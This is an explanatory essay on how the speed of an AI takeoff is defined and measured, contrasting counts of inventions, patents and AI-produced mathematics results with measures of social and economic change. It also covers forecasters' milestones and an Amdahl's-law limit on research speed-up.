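# Fast and slow technological takeoff: counting new technologies or measuring social change

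## What takeoff means and why people judge its speed differently

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which the technology goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The word fits earlier technologies too, since steam power and electricity each went from curiosity to necessity over decades. Researchers have argued about the speed of an AI takeoff since the late 2000s, mostly because it determines how long governments, companies and safety researchers would have to notice and respond to problems. In much of that argument, people who call takeoff "fast" and people who call it "slow" have been timing different things.

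Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that range from matching a typical human in most professions to matching or beating the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

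An invention happens when somebody first makes a thing that works. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, is the spread of that thing into ordinary use. AGI and superintelligence refer to inventions, while transformative AI refers to how a society changes once people put an invention to use. Forecasters who switch from one kind of term to the other are then predicting something different, usually without noticing.

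### Start, length and shape

People tend to confuse when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and whether it comes smoothly or in a jump. Forecasters call the question of when it starts "timelines", and it can divide people who agree on much else. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted two of them in November 2026: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI improves AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. These estimates are about the date and don't show how long either man expects the explosion to last.

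The dispute over smoothness lasted longer and was mostly about the word "slow". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, popularised "slow takeoff" for a path on which AI speeds up the economy gradually before the most powerful systems appear. His test compares how quickly world output doubles. He also expected takeoff to start later than his opponents did, so "slow" came to suggest "a long way off" as well. Raemon, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected to the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff takes more calendar time, as almost any newcomer would.

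Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less time than a sharp one. On a smooth path, people use AI for AI development early and each improvement helps with the next, whereas on a sharp path AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same mechanism in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, and later systems close to human level do the vast majority of it, so the late stages take much less time than anyone would guess from the early ones. In Alexander's sketch, a sudden takeoff would come from a single insight that carries AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

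One reply under Raemon's post used an example to show that the three questions are independent. Suppose that training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> arithmetic operations and training a superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup>. Both figures may be decades out of reach, so takeoff would start late. But the superintelligence needs only about three times as much computation, and developers who are scaling up quickly could close that gap in a year. Progress could be perfectly smooth throughout. Neither "slow" nor "fast" describes this takeoff, which is late, short and smooth.

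Other replies criticized the proposed substitutes. One commenter objected that "smooth" and "soft" sound reassuring, although a person outside the laboratories might experience a smooth curve as very abrupt. Some saw no harm in "slow" and "fast" as long as everyone treats them as ends of a scale. The most useful suggestion was to replace the paired adjectives with a stated start, end and length, because "slow" means more than ten years to one speaker and more than six months to another. The commenter who suggested this cares about the period from when senior officials realize what is coming until the first AI systems that could take over the world if they tried, because unprecedented government action could still happen then.

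Christiano's use of "slow" shows how misleading the word can be. One commenter remembered him comparing his "slow" takeoff to the Industrial Revolution run a hundred times faster, which would fit about 150 years of change into a year and a half. Another thought he meant five to ten years. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

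### Clocks and their endpoints

The best-known attempt to define takeoff speed by duration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff from when a system reaches roughly human level to when one far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Takeoff is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these bands based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, institutions can respond and developers can test somewhat stronger systems one after another, while over days hardly anyone can respond at all. Most of the forecasts debated in 2026 run from a few months to several years, so nearly all of them fall in the same band, moderate.

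Other writers used different measures. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, a single system outruns everyone's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson expected many projects with none far ahead, and his view was called "slow" even though he thought the world economy might double within months. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity, and allowed for "political time", which runs faster when society changes faster. By 2020 about a dozen such definitions were in circulation, and two people could easily talk for a long time before finding out that they were using different ones.

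Bostrom measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, but Tom Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about an earlier period, between AI that has a huge impact while still falling short of humans and AI that equals them. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, he therefore measures takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes the AI needs and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. It also means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

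The calculation divides the extra "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) needed to train the 100% system rather than the 20% one by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude more, though anything from one to eight orders seemed plausible. If human investment alone raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes eight years. A fuller model, in which AI helps with research along the way, cut this to about five years. Averaging over uncertainty in the inputs lowered the median to about three years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5.

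Davidson called his starting line "fairly arbitrary". A threshold of 5% might be met by one or two successes such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Different definitions of takeoff give quite different answers, even from the same forecaster using the same model. When Davidson applied the same percentages to tasks in software and hardware research, the median rose from 2.9 years to 4.3, because AI may automate much of that research before it reaches 20% of the wider economy, so the measured period starts sooner. For the stretch that Bostrom had timed, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess was less than a year.

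Both definitions are now part of the history of the subject. Forecasters in late 2026 mostly watch for milestones inside AI research itself, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the most detailed set:

- Automated Coder: AI that can do all the coding at a project trying to build AGI, and so replace its entire coding staff.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can fully automate AI research and development.
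- Superintelligent AI Researcher: AI whose lead over the project's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence: AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

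In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concentrate on two of these milestones, the SAR and TED-AI. They describe the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world with no AI. They all expect it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These milestones are much more precise than "human-level", but having several of them means that takeoff can be timed between different pairs. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. A different pair of milestones would have given different odds. The higher milestones also depend on translating skill at AI research into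 skill at everything else, and the group says its translation is very rough.

How much the choice of rungs can matter is easiest to see in a model simple enough to work through by hand. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes capability with an index *F* that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Its rate of increase is

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* · 10<sup>*F*</sup> · √(*xK*)

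where *K* is a laboratory's computing power, *x* is the share that goes to capability research and *θ* is a constant. The middle term makes research ten times as productive at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. Computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. With half of all computing power in research, the whole passage takes 18 months. The index reaches its midpoint only after about 15 of them, which leaves about 3 months for the second half. Cut it finer, and the equation gives roughly 11 months for the first quarter of the index, then 4, then 2, then 1. At the finish capability is rising about 28 times as fast as at the start.

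A person who starts the clock at the Automated Coder will report a takeoff of 18 months, and a person who starts it at the index's midpoint will report three months. The curve has no jump. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative, so the figures should not be treated as a forecast, and the index has no natural unit that would make its midpoint special. The length also depends on what the laboratories do. In the same model, a rule that held every laboratory to the research share best for all of them jointly would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69.

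Endpoints can also be events other than the arrival of a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) counts six things people may mean when they ask how long there is. They may mean the time until someone develops a system with particular abilities, or until AI has taken over AI research and humans are out of the loop. They may also mean the time until AI has an impact in the physical world, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI visibly takes over, or everyone dies. Mowshowitz sees good reasons to care about each. Some of these endpoints concern the machine and others the world around it, and the time between the two kinds could be short or very long.

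### What a capability clock leaves open

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both measure takeoff up to the moment a system exists. Sarma and colleagues separate that moment from two later ones. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap comes from wording, since the same researchers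 gave quite different answers to questions that look nearly equivalent, but full automation also requires employers to install the machines.

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the years between world economic growth of 5% a year and growth of 30%, which would have captured some of this. Growth is easy to measure, but he set this option aside because bottlenecks might limit AI's effect on output even if AI became enormously capable, and he wanted to time the capability. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it means that his three years are the time until AI *could* replace all human cognitive work. He lists the delays between developing AI and deploying it among the things his model leaves out.

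Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting since 2018, described an example of the gap to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Cotra was on a panel in New York with a few people concerned about safety and several venture capitalists and technologists. The moderator asked whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030, then about five years away. About seven of the ten panellists raised their hands. He then asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten said it would create more. On those figures, at least five people gave both answers. Cotra, who was in neither majority, could not see how to reconcile the two answers.

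The panel's answers could be consistent, since a panellist might have believed that AGI would exist in 2030 but that employers would take many more years to reorganise around it. But when Cotra pressed some of them afterwards, they instead questioned what AGI really means and said "we kind of already have AGI". So the show of hands is poor evidence that the panel had thought about slow adoption. More likely, several of them had replaced an extreme definition of AGI with a mild one without saying so. Cotra thinks this habit has made people stop caring when AGI arrives, since it has apparently arrived already and not much has changed.

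Expectations about social change also shape the AI policies people favor. According to Cotra, people who want to accelerate AI often assume that by default its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and they would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe assume that upheaval in every area will come within perhaps five years, one year, or a few months, and they would like to stretch that to ten years. Although one camp wants to speed AI up and the other wants to slow it down, the timelines they want are closer together than the ones they predict.

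### Counting inventions or measuring change

Most of these disagreements stem from two ways of measuring speed. A count measure is the number of new technologies or discoveries that appear in a given time. An impact measure is how much society changes in that time: what work people do, where they live, how much they produce, and who governs them and how. Cotra's forecast that the world could make some 10,000 years of technical progress by 2050, rather than 25, is close to a count. The panel's question about jobs was about impact. The two measures need not agree, and in the past each has sometimes shown faster change than the other.

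| | Little social change | Much social change |
|---|---|---|
| Many inventions | Computers and the internet in rich countries, late twentieth century: growth stayed near 2% a year | The Industrial Revolution: growth rose from well below 1% a year to about 2% |
| Few inventions | The world around 3000 BC: growth of perhaps 0.1% a year | Electric power in American factories in the 1920s: the key inventions were decades old when productivity rose across the sector |

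Cotra gave the growth figures to 80,000 Hours, and the one for 3000 BC is a guess because no economic records survive from that time. An economy doubles in about 700 years at 0.1% annual growth and in 35 years at 2%. The factory example comes from research cited by Sarma and colleagues, which found that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. The example fits its table cell only if one considers electric power alone, because the 1920s had many other inventions.

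Readers are most likely to dispute the top left cell, where "little social change" means little change in the pace of economic growth, one of several measures of impact. According to Cotra, mainstream economists point out that radio, television, computers and the internet all arrived without any visible rise in the growth rate, and they expect the same of AI. On this view, new technology keeps growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen. Someone who looked instead at how people spend their evenings, find work or meet a spouse would move the computer and the internet to the right column.

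## Counting inventions, patents and discoveries

Most people would call the late twentieth century a time of many inventions, but to be sure of it somebody has to count them. The sewing machine shows how much such a count depends on the person doing it. Elias Howe received an American patent for one in 1846. Over the next five years inventors filed sixteen closely related patents, all for improvements to it, according to Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*. Anyone who wants to turn these into a count has to settle four things:

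- Unit: the sewing machine could be one invention, seventeen patents, or part of a larger item such as the mechanisation of clothing.
- Source: patent records hold whatever inventors chose to patent, while a historian's list holds what the historian knew about and thought important.
- Weights: if all items count equally, a small improvement adds as much as Howe's original machine. To avoid this, the counter has to decide what makes an invention important, which could be its influence on later inventions or its effect on society.
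- Denominator: the number of items per year shows how fast new things appear. The number per person or per researcher shows how productive people are at inventing, and it can fall while the yearly total rises.

The total number of new ideas per year matters more for the speed of a takeoff than the number per person. An idea remains available to everyone else when one person uses it, so a world of eight billion people doesn't need eight times as many ideas as a world of one billion to change as much. Some of the best-known studies still report the number per person, and their conclusions depend on that choice.

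### Lists of inventions

The American sociologist William Ogburn was among the first to count inventions. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, with a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions arrive once the knowledge they need is in place, whoever is working on them. Ogburn also expected inventions to come faster and faster, since most new ones combine old ones and a larger stock allows more combinations. The total in their list depends on the unit, because the 148 entries become at least 296 if each inventor's work is counted separately.

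Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, makes the opposite claim, that invention has been slowing since Victorian times. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner 2005) starts from 8,583 important events listed in Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's history of science and technology. Huebner kept the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The rate was highest in the 1840s. A smooth curve through the data peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer.

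The curve has the equation

*r* = 15.11 · *P*<sup>0.3078</sup> · exp(−0.00001732 · [*P*<sup>0.3078</sup> (*t* − 1832)]<sup>2</sup>)

where *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is the world's population in billions and *t* is the year. It is a bell curve, with an adjustment that makes the bell taller and narrower as population grows. Huebner gives populations of 1.625 billion for 1900 and 6.12 billion for 2000. With those figures the equation yields 15.7 events per billion people in 1900 and 5.9 in 2000, a fall of more than 60%. Multiplied by population, the same curve yields about 26 events a year in 1900 and 36 in 2000, which is a rise of about 40%. So the most famous evidence that innovation is declining also shows more innovation per year at the end of the century than at its start.

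Huebner preferred the number of inventions per head because he thought that, if technology had no limit, people would have more and more to build on and each of them should become ever more productive at inventing. A fall would then mean that a limit is near. He fitted a bell curve to the data and, from the area under it, estimated that by 2004 humanity had reached 85% of everything it would ever be economical to invent, and that it would reach 95% in 2038. But every bell curve has a finite area, so fitting one guarantees a limit. The data can show that inventions per head fell, but the 85% comes from the choice of curve.

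Some of the fall may also come from where population grew. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, described the finding in terms of the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That share could shrink simply because population grew fastest in countries where few people had the schooling or money to do research. Huebner saw this problem, which is one reason he also looked at American patents. In another reply in the same journal, the futurist John Smart argued that a growing part of innovation happens inside machines, where people who compile histories don't notice it.

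In 2012, the researcher Woodley compared Huebner's figures with three other indices. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that they correlated at 0.865 with the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This makes it unlikely that the nineteenth-century peak is a quirk of Bunch and Hellemans's list. The comparison can't rule out biases shared by everyone who writes history, and Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it doesn't cover the decades people disagree about most.

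Limited hindsight could bias a list like this in either direction. Historians need time to see which inventions mattered, so a book published in 2004 probably missed some important work from the 1990s. It may also have included recent events that no one will care about in a century. Huebner noticed that 37 of the entries between 1981 and 2003 are space shuttle missions, most of which a stricter editor would cut. He concluded that the true decline was steeper than his curve. That is right only if the list includes more unimportant recent events than it misses important ones, which can't be determined from the list itself.

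Huebner forecast that the rate in 2024 would be below three events per billion people, lower than in the best years of the Dark Ages. With about eight billion people alive, that would be fewer than about 24 important developments worldwide. His data end in 2003. He named a few inventions that could reverse the decline, including artificial intelligence.

### Milestones and recent events

Other lists cover far longer periods and seem to show enormous acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones that run from the early universe and the origin of life to the computer. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lie close to a straight line, so the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. He had already claimed in 2001 that the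 rate of progress doubles every decade.

Theodore Modis, who also replied to Huebner, had collected many of these lists himself. In a 2002 article he fitted thirteen sets of milestones with an exponential curve, which rises without limit, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. He thought the logistic fitted better. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would fall from then on. Kurzweil and Modis made opposite forecasts from much the same milestones.

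The main objection to both is that people remember recent events better. Suppose an author picks ten milestones from the last hundred years, ten from the nine hundred years before that and ten from the nine thousand years before that. The average gap falls from 900 years to 90 and then to 10. These milestones make a straight line when plotted Kurzweil's way, whatever actually happened. An author who picked milestones the same way in 1500 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500.

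Agreement among fifteen lists is weak evidence against recency bias, since all fifteen authors lived at about the same time. A better test would use lists from different centuries. If lists from 1800 and 1900 also show change speeding up until the year they were written, then at least some of the acceleration comes from when the authors lived.

*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an essay from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, gives anecdotal evidence that people have long felt technological change was speeding up. The historian Henry Adams was overwhelmed by a giant dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900. In 1970 Alvin Toffler wrote that the changes then under way were probably bigger than the industrial revolution. ITIF takes this as a sign that the feeling is an illusion. It could be, but real exponential growth would also produce the feeling, because each generation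 would see faster change than any before it. In that case Adams and Toffler would both have been right.

### Patents

Counts of American patents have supported very different stories, although patents look like a better source because a government office dates and numbers every one. Huebner divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population and found that this rate peaked in 1916. According to the magazine Reason (2005), the rate then fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Kelly and colleagues count all patents per head, and their series is almost flat from 1870 to 1930, dips until 1980 and then rises sharply. The two series probably differ partly because Huebner left out foreign inventors and stopped in 1999.

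ITIF cites growth of 3.8% a year in American patents from 2006 to 2015 as evidence that technological change is not speeding up. But a number growing at that rate doubles in less than nineteen years, so somebody arguing for acceleration could cite the same figure.

The larger problem is that the number of patents depends on why people file them. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* gives the example of defensive patenting, in which companies acquire patents mainly to protect themselves against rivals. A company that switches to this strategy may file many more patents without inventing anything more. The number also depends on patent law, which the Adam Smith Institute notes changed a lot over the period that Huebner studied.

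Patents also differ hugely in importance. The usual remedy is to weight each one by how many later patents cite it, but this works badly over long periods because the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Bell's telephone patent of 1876 had no recorded citation until 1956 and only ten by 2018. A patent for a "Method of swinging on a swing", granted to a five-year-old in 2002, has eleven citations, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. An index based on citations over ten years shows essentially no innovation before the 1940s.

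Kelly and colleagues therefore used the wording of the patents. Their idea is that an important patent differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones. They applied it to more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010, in these steps:

1. Weight each word in a patent by how often the patent uses it and how rare it was in earlier patents. The second part is the logarithm of the number of earlier patents divided by one plus the number that contain the word.
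2. Compare patents in pairs. A pair scores 0 if the two have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The median score is 0.078, so most patents have little to do with one another.
3. Add up the patent's scores with all patents filed in the five years before it (its backward similarity) and with all those filed in the ten years after it (its forward similarity).
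4. Divide the forward similarity by the backward similarity:

importance = forward similarity / backward similarity

Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor shows why the first step uses only earlier patents. It was among the first patents to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeated. If rarity were measured over the whole period, the phrase would count as common and get little weight, precisely because Tesla's patent was so influential. Kelly and colleagues instead weight the terms in each pair of patents by how rare they were when the older patent appeared.

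The division does a different job. In 1990 General Motors received a patent for an alternating current ignition system. It resembles many later patents, but it also resembles many earlier ones, so its ratio is low. Tesla's has the high forward similarity without the high backward similarity. The same difference appears when one counts only very similar patents, those with a score of at least 0.5, in the five years on either side:

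| Patent | Very similar patents before | Very similar patents after |
|---|---|---|
| Howe's sewing machine | 0 | 16 |
| Edison's film projector | 2 | 12 |
| Bell's telegraph patent that led to the telephone | 4 | 11 |
| A cover for petroleum lamps, chosen at random | 7 | 5 |

Kelly and colleagues adjust each patent's score by subtracting the average for all patents issued in the same year, which removes the effects of changing language. They call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs, and their index is the number of breakthroughs each year divided by the US population. The index has three high periods. The first, from 1870 to 1880, includes the telephone and electric light, and the second, from 1920 to 1935, includes plastics and other chemicals. The third, which began in 1985 and was still under way when the data ended in 2010, includes computing, genetics and telecommunications. Huebner's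 peak of 1873 falls inside the first period, but the index does not show the long decline he saw afterwards.

As a check, they looked up about 250 patents that historians and the patent office consider significant. On average these ranked above 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. The method still puts pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. A rise of one standard deviation in the index also goes with 0.5% to 2% higher annual productivity growth over the following decade. This is encouraging, but three waves in 170 years is a small sample.

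The index still has some of the problems of raw counts. Because it subtracts each year's average, it can't register a general rise or fall in the quality of patents. It also counts breakthroughs rather than their share of all patents, so a year with twice as many patents will tend to have about twice as many breakthroughs. The wave after 1985 coincides with the surge in raw patents, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that fashions such as software patenting can make patents look influential. I am more confident in the first two waves, when the raw count was flat or falling.

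The method is also hard to use for observing an AI takeoff, because it needs ten years of later patents to score each patent. A patent from 2026 gets its score in 2036, long after takeoff would be over under most current forecasts.

### Research effort

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked at how much work each advance takes. Their paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) rests on a simple equation:

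growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Computer chips are their best-known case. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. ITIF quotes their finding that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed roughly constant, the equation implies that research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over about four decades, that is a fall of roughly 7% a year, and the industry had to double its research staff every ten years to keep the same pace. Bloom and his co-authors also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

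This agrees better with Huebner than one might expect. In both studies, each person achieves less, but the total holds up because there are more people. Huebner inferred that technology has a limit, whereas Bloom and his co-authors inferred that advances require more and more researchers, so progress can continue as long as a society can find them. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers could grow much faster than the number required. If they can't, slower growth in the number of human researchers will eventually mean slower progress.

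The result depends on treating a doubling as the unit. Each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the previous ones together, so if we counted transistors instead, research productivity would have risen by a factor of many thousands. A doubling seems the more sensible unit because a chip with twice as many transistors is nowhere near twice as useful, but choosing it depends on that judgement about usefulness.

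### The OpenAI manuscripts

All these choices came up at once on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems in mathematics and computer science, all by an AI model that it had not released. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It solved 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics.

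| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts posted | 722 |
| Manuscripts left the next day | 719 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems solved from the "top 500" | 90 |
| Results of the highest theoretical interest | at least 3 |
| Share of posed problems solved or advanced | about 9% |
| Share of posed problems fully solved | about 6% |

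All of these counts describe the same event. The number of manuscripts is the least informative, because it depends on how the results are divided into papers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures. But the computer science results fill 73 papers, nearly 50% more than the 50 papers in combinatorics. The number of mistakes also depends on what is counted. All three withdrawals came from a single sign error, which spoiled an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

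A stricter count might include only theorems that a computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, counts 290 that came with code in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and leaving them out gives about 250. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

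The success rate measures how often the model succeeds on problems that OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that the company reported 45% in an earlier announcement. The drop to 9% probably reflects the choice of problems more than any change in the model. Measuring pace by success rate would require giving successive models the same problems. Comparing the model with people is even harder, because nobody records how many open problems mathematicians try and then abandon.

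Rates of discovery per day or per researcher are also hard to calculate. Leech and colleagues suggest that 6 October may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, but that is when the results were posted, and some of the manuscripts are dated September. It is also unclear what "per researcher" would mean. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

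Cost per result may be the best replacement. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate it at $100 to $1,000, not counting failures. If the model spent as much on each problem it failed to solve, the cost per success was nearer $1,000 to $11,000. Even $11,000 would pay for only a few weeks of a mathematician's work.

The incentive to publish affected this count as much as the incentive to patent affects other counts. A group of mathematicians advising on AI had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and OpenAI refused. If OpenAI had agreed, the count for October would have been close to zero, even though the model would have had the same abilities.

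An unweighted count adds one for each result, however important it is. One of the 372 results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In October the model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which for the zeta function includes the October theorem, so a historian might one day list the two as a single event. Another result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as *n* (log *n*)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup>, compared with *n* log *n* for the standard method. For a billion data points, and ignoring constant factors, that saves less than one part in a trillion.

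Counts are still a good way to see how quickly new possibilities are appearing when the change is so large that the choice of unit hardly matters. Leech and colleagues point out that five years earlier, in 2021, AI systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. The number for AI that year was zero, whether one counts manuscripts, problems, full solutions or only the three greatest results. Counts also register new possibilities at once, long before they could show up in wages or economic growth.

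They may take a while to show up there. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results and doesn't expect anyone to use the new Fourier transform soon. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical. But someone has to understand the ideas first, unless people decide to leave that to AI as well.

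## Years of technical progress per calendar year

It is hard to say whether 372 mathematics problems is a lot, because nobody knows how many of them mathematicians would have solved in the same period without AI. A rate avoids part of this difficulty by comparing a field with its own past. The research speed-up is how many years of progress, at the earlier, human-driven pace, a field makes in one calendar year. If chemists and their AI systems achieve in 2030 what used to take chemists a decade, the speed-up is ten. This is still a count measure, because it covers what people discover and build for the first time, regardless of what society then does with it.

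Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, applies the idea to physical technology. She finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to time a takeoff with, and thinks it is hard to explain how capable a superintelligence is without naming something it could do in the real world. So she starts from the average rate at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes over the last 20 years or so, in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of these people, and asks how many years of progress at that rate the fields will make in each calendar year afterward. Fixing the date lets people who disagree about timelines compare their answers. The assumption covers only intellectual work, so people or machines still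 have to build the equipment and run the experiments.

Cotra describes three paths. On the fast one, AI that has taken over AI research spends months improving itself until it is unfathomably superhuman, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI creates things that would have taken people centuries. Cotra's markers are molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer), reversible computing (which could use far less energy than today's computing) and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

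AI improves AI on the slow path too, but the process can't fully get going until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. It therefore builds more gradually, and physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all of science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

On the last path there is no takeoff. AI either makes research modestly faster or is needed just to keep up the old pace when progress would otherwise have stalled. In the second case the speed-up factor would be exactly one, even though AI was doing all the thinking. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect something like this path.

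The path matters a great deal to governments. On the fast path, a country six months ahead in AI might end up centuries ahead in weapons, whereas with no takeoff it would be about six months ahead.

### Work that AI can't speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a century of progress in a decade, which is a speed-up of ten. Whether that is possible depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. Let *b* be the share of research time that stays as slow as before, and suppose that everything else runs *k* times as fast. Then

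speed-up = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. If a project used to last ten years, with *b* = 0.2 and *k* = 100, the two slow years remain two years, while the other eight shrink to 29 days. The project now takes about 2.08 years, a speed-up of 4.8, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5.

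| Share that can't be sped up (*b*) | Rest runs 10 times as fast | Rest runs 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible if *b* exceeds 0.1, however good the AI is. The 10,000 years of progress by 2050 that Cotra considers possible would average about 400 years per calendar year. To reach that rate, the work that AI can't speed up would have to take less than a day of each year that the research used to take.

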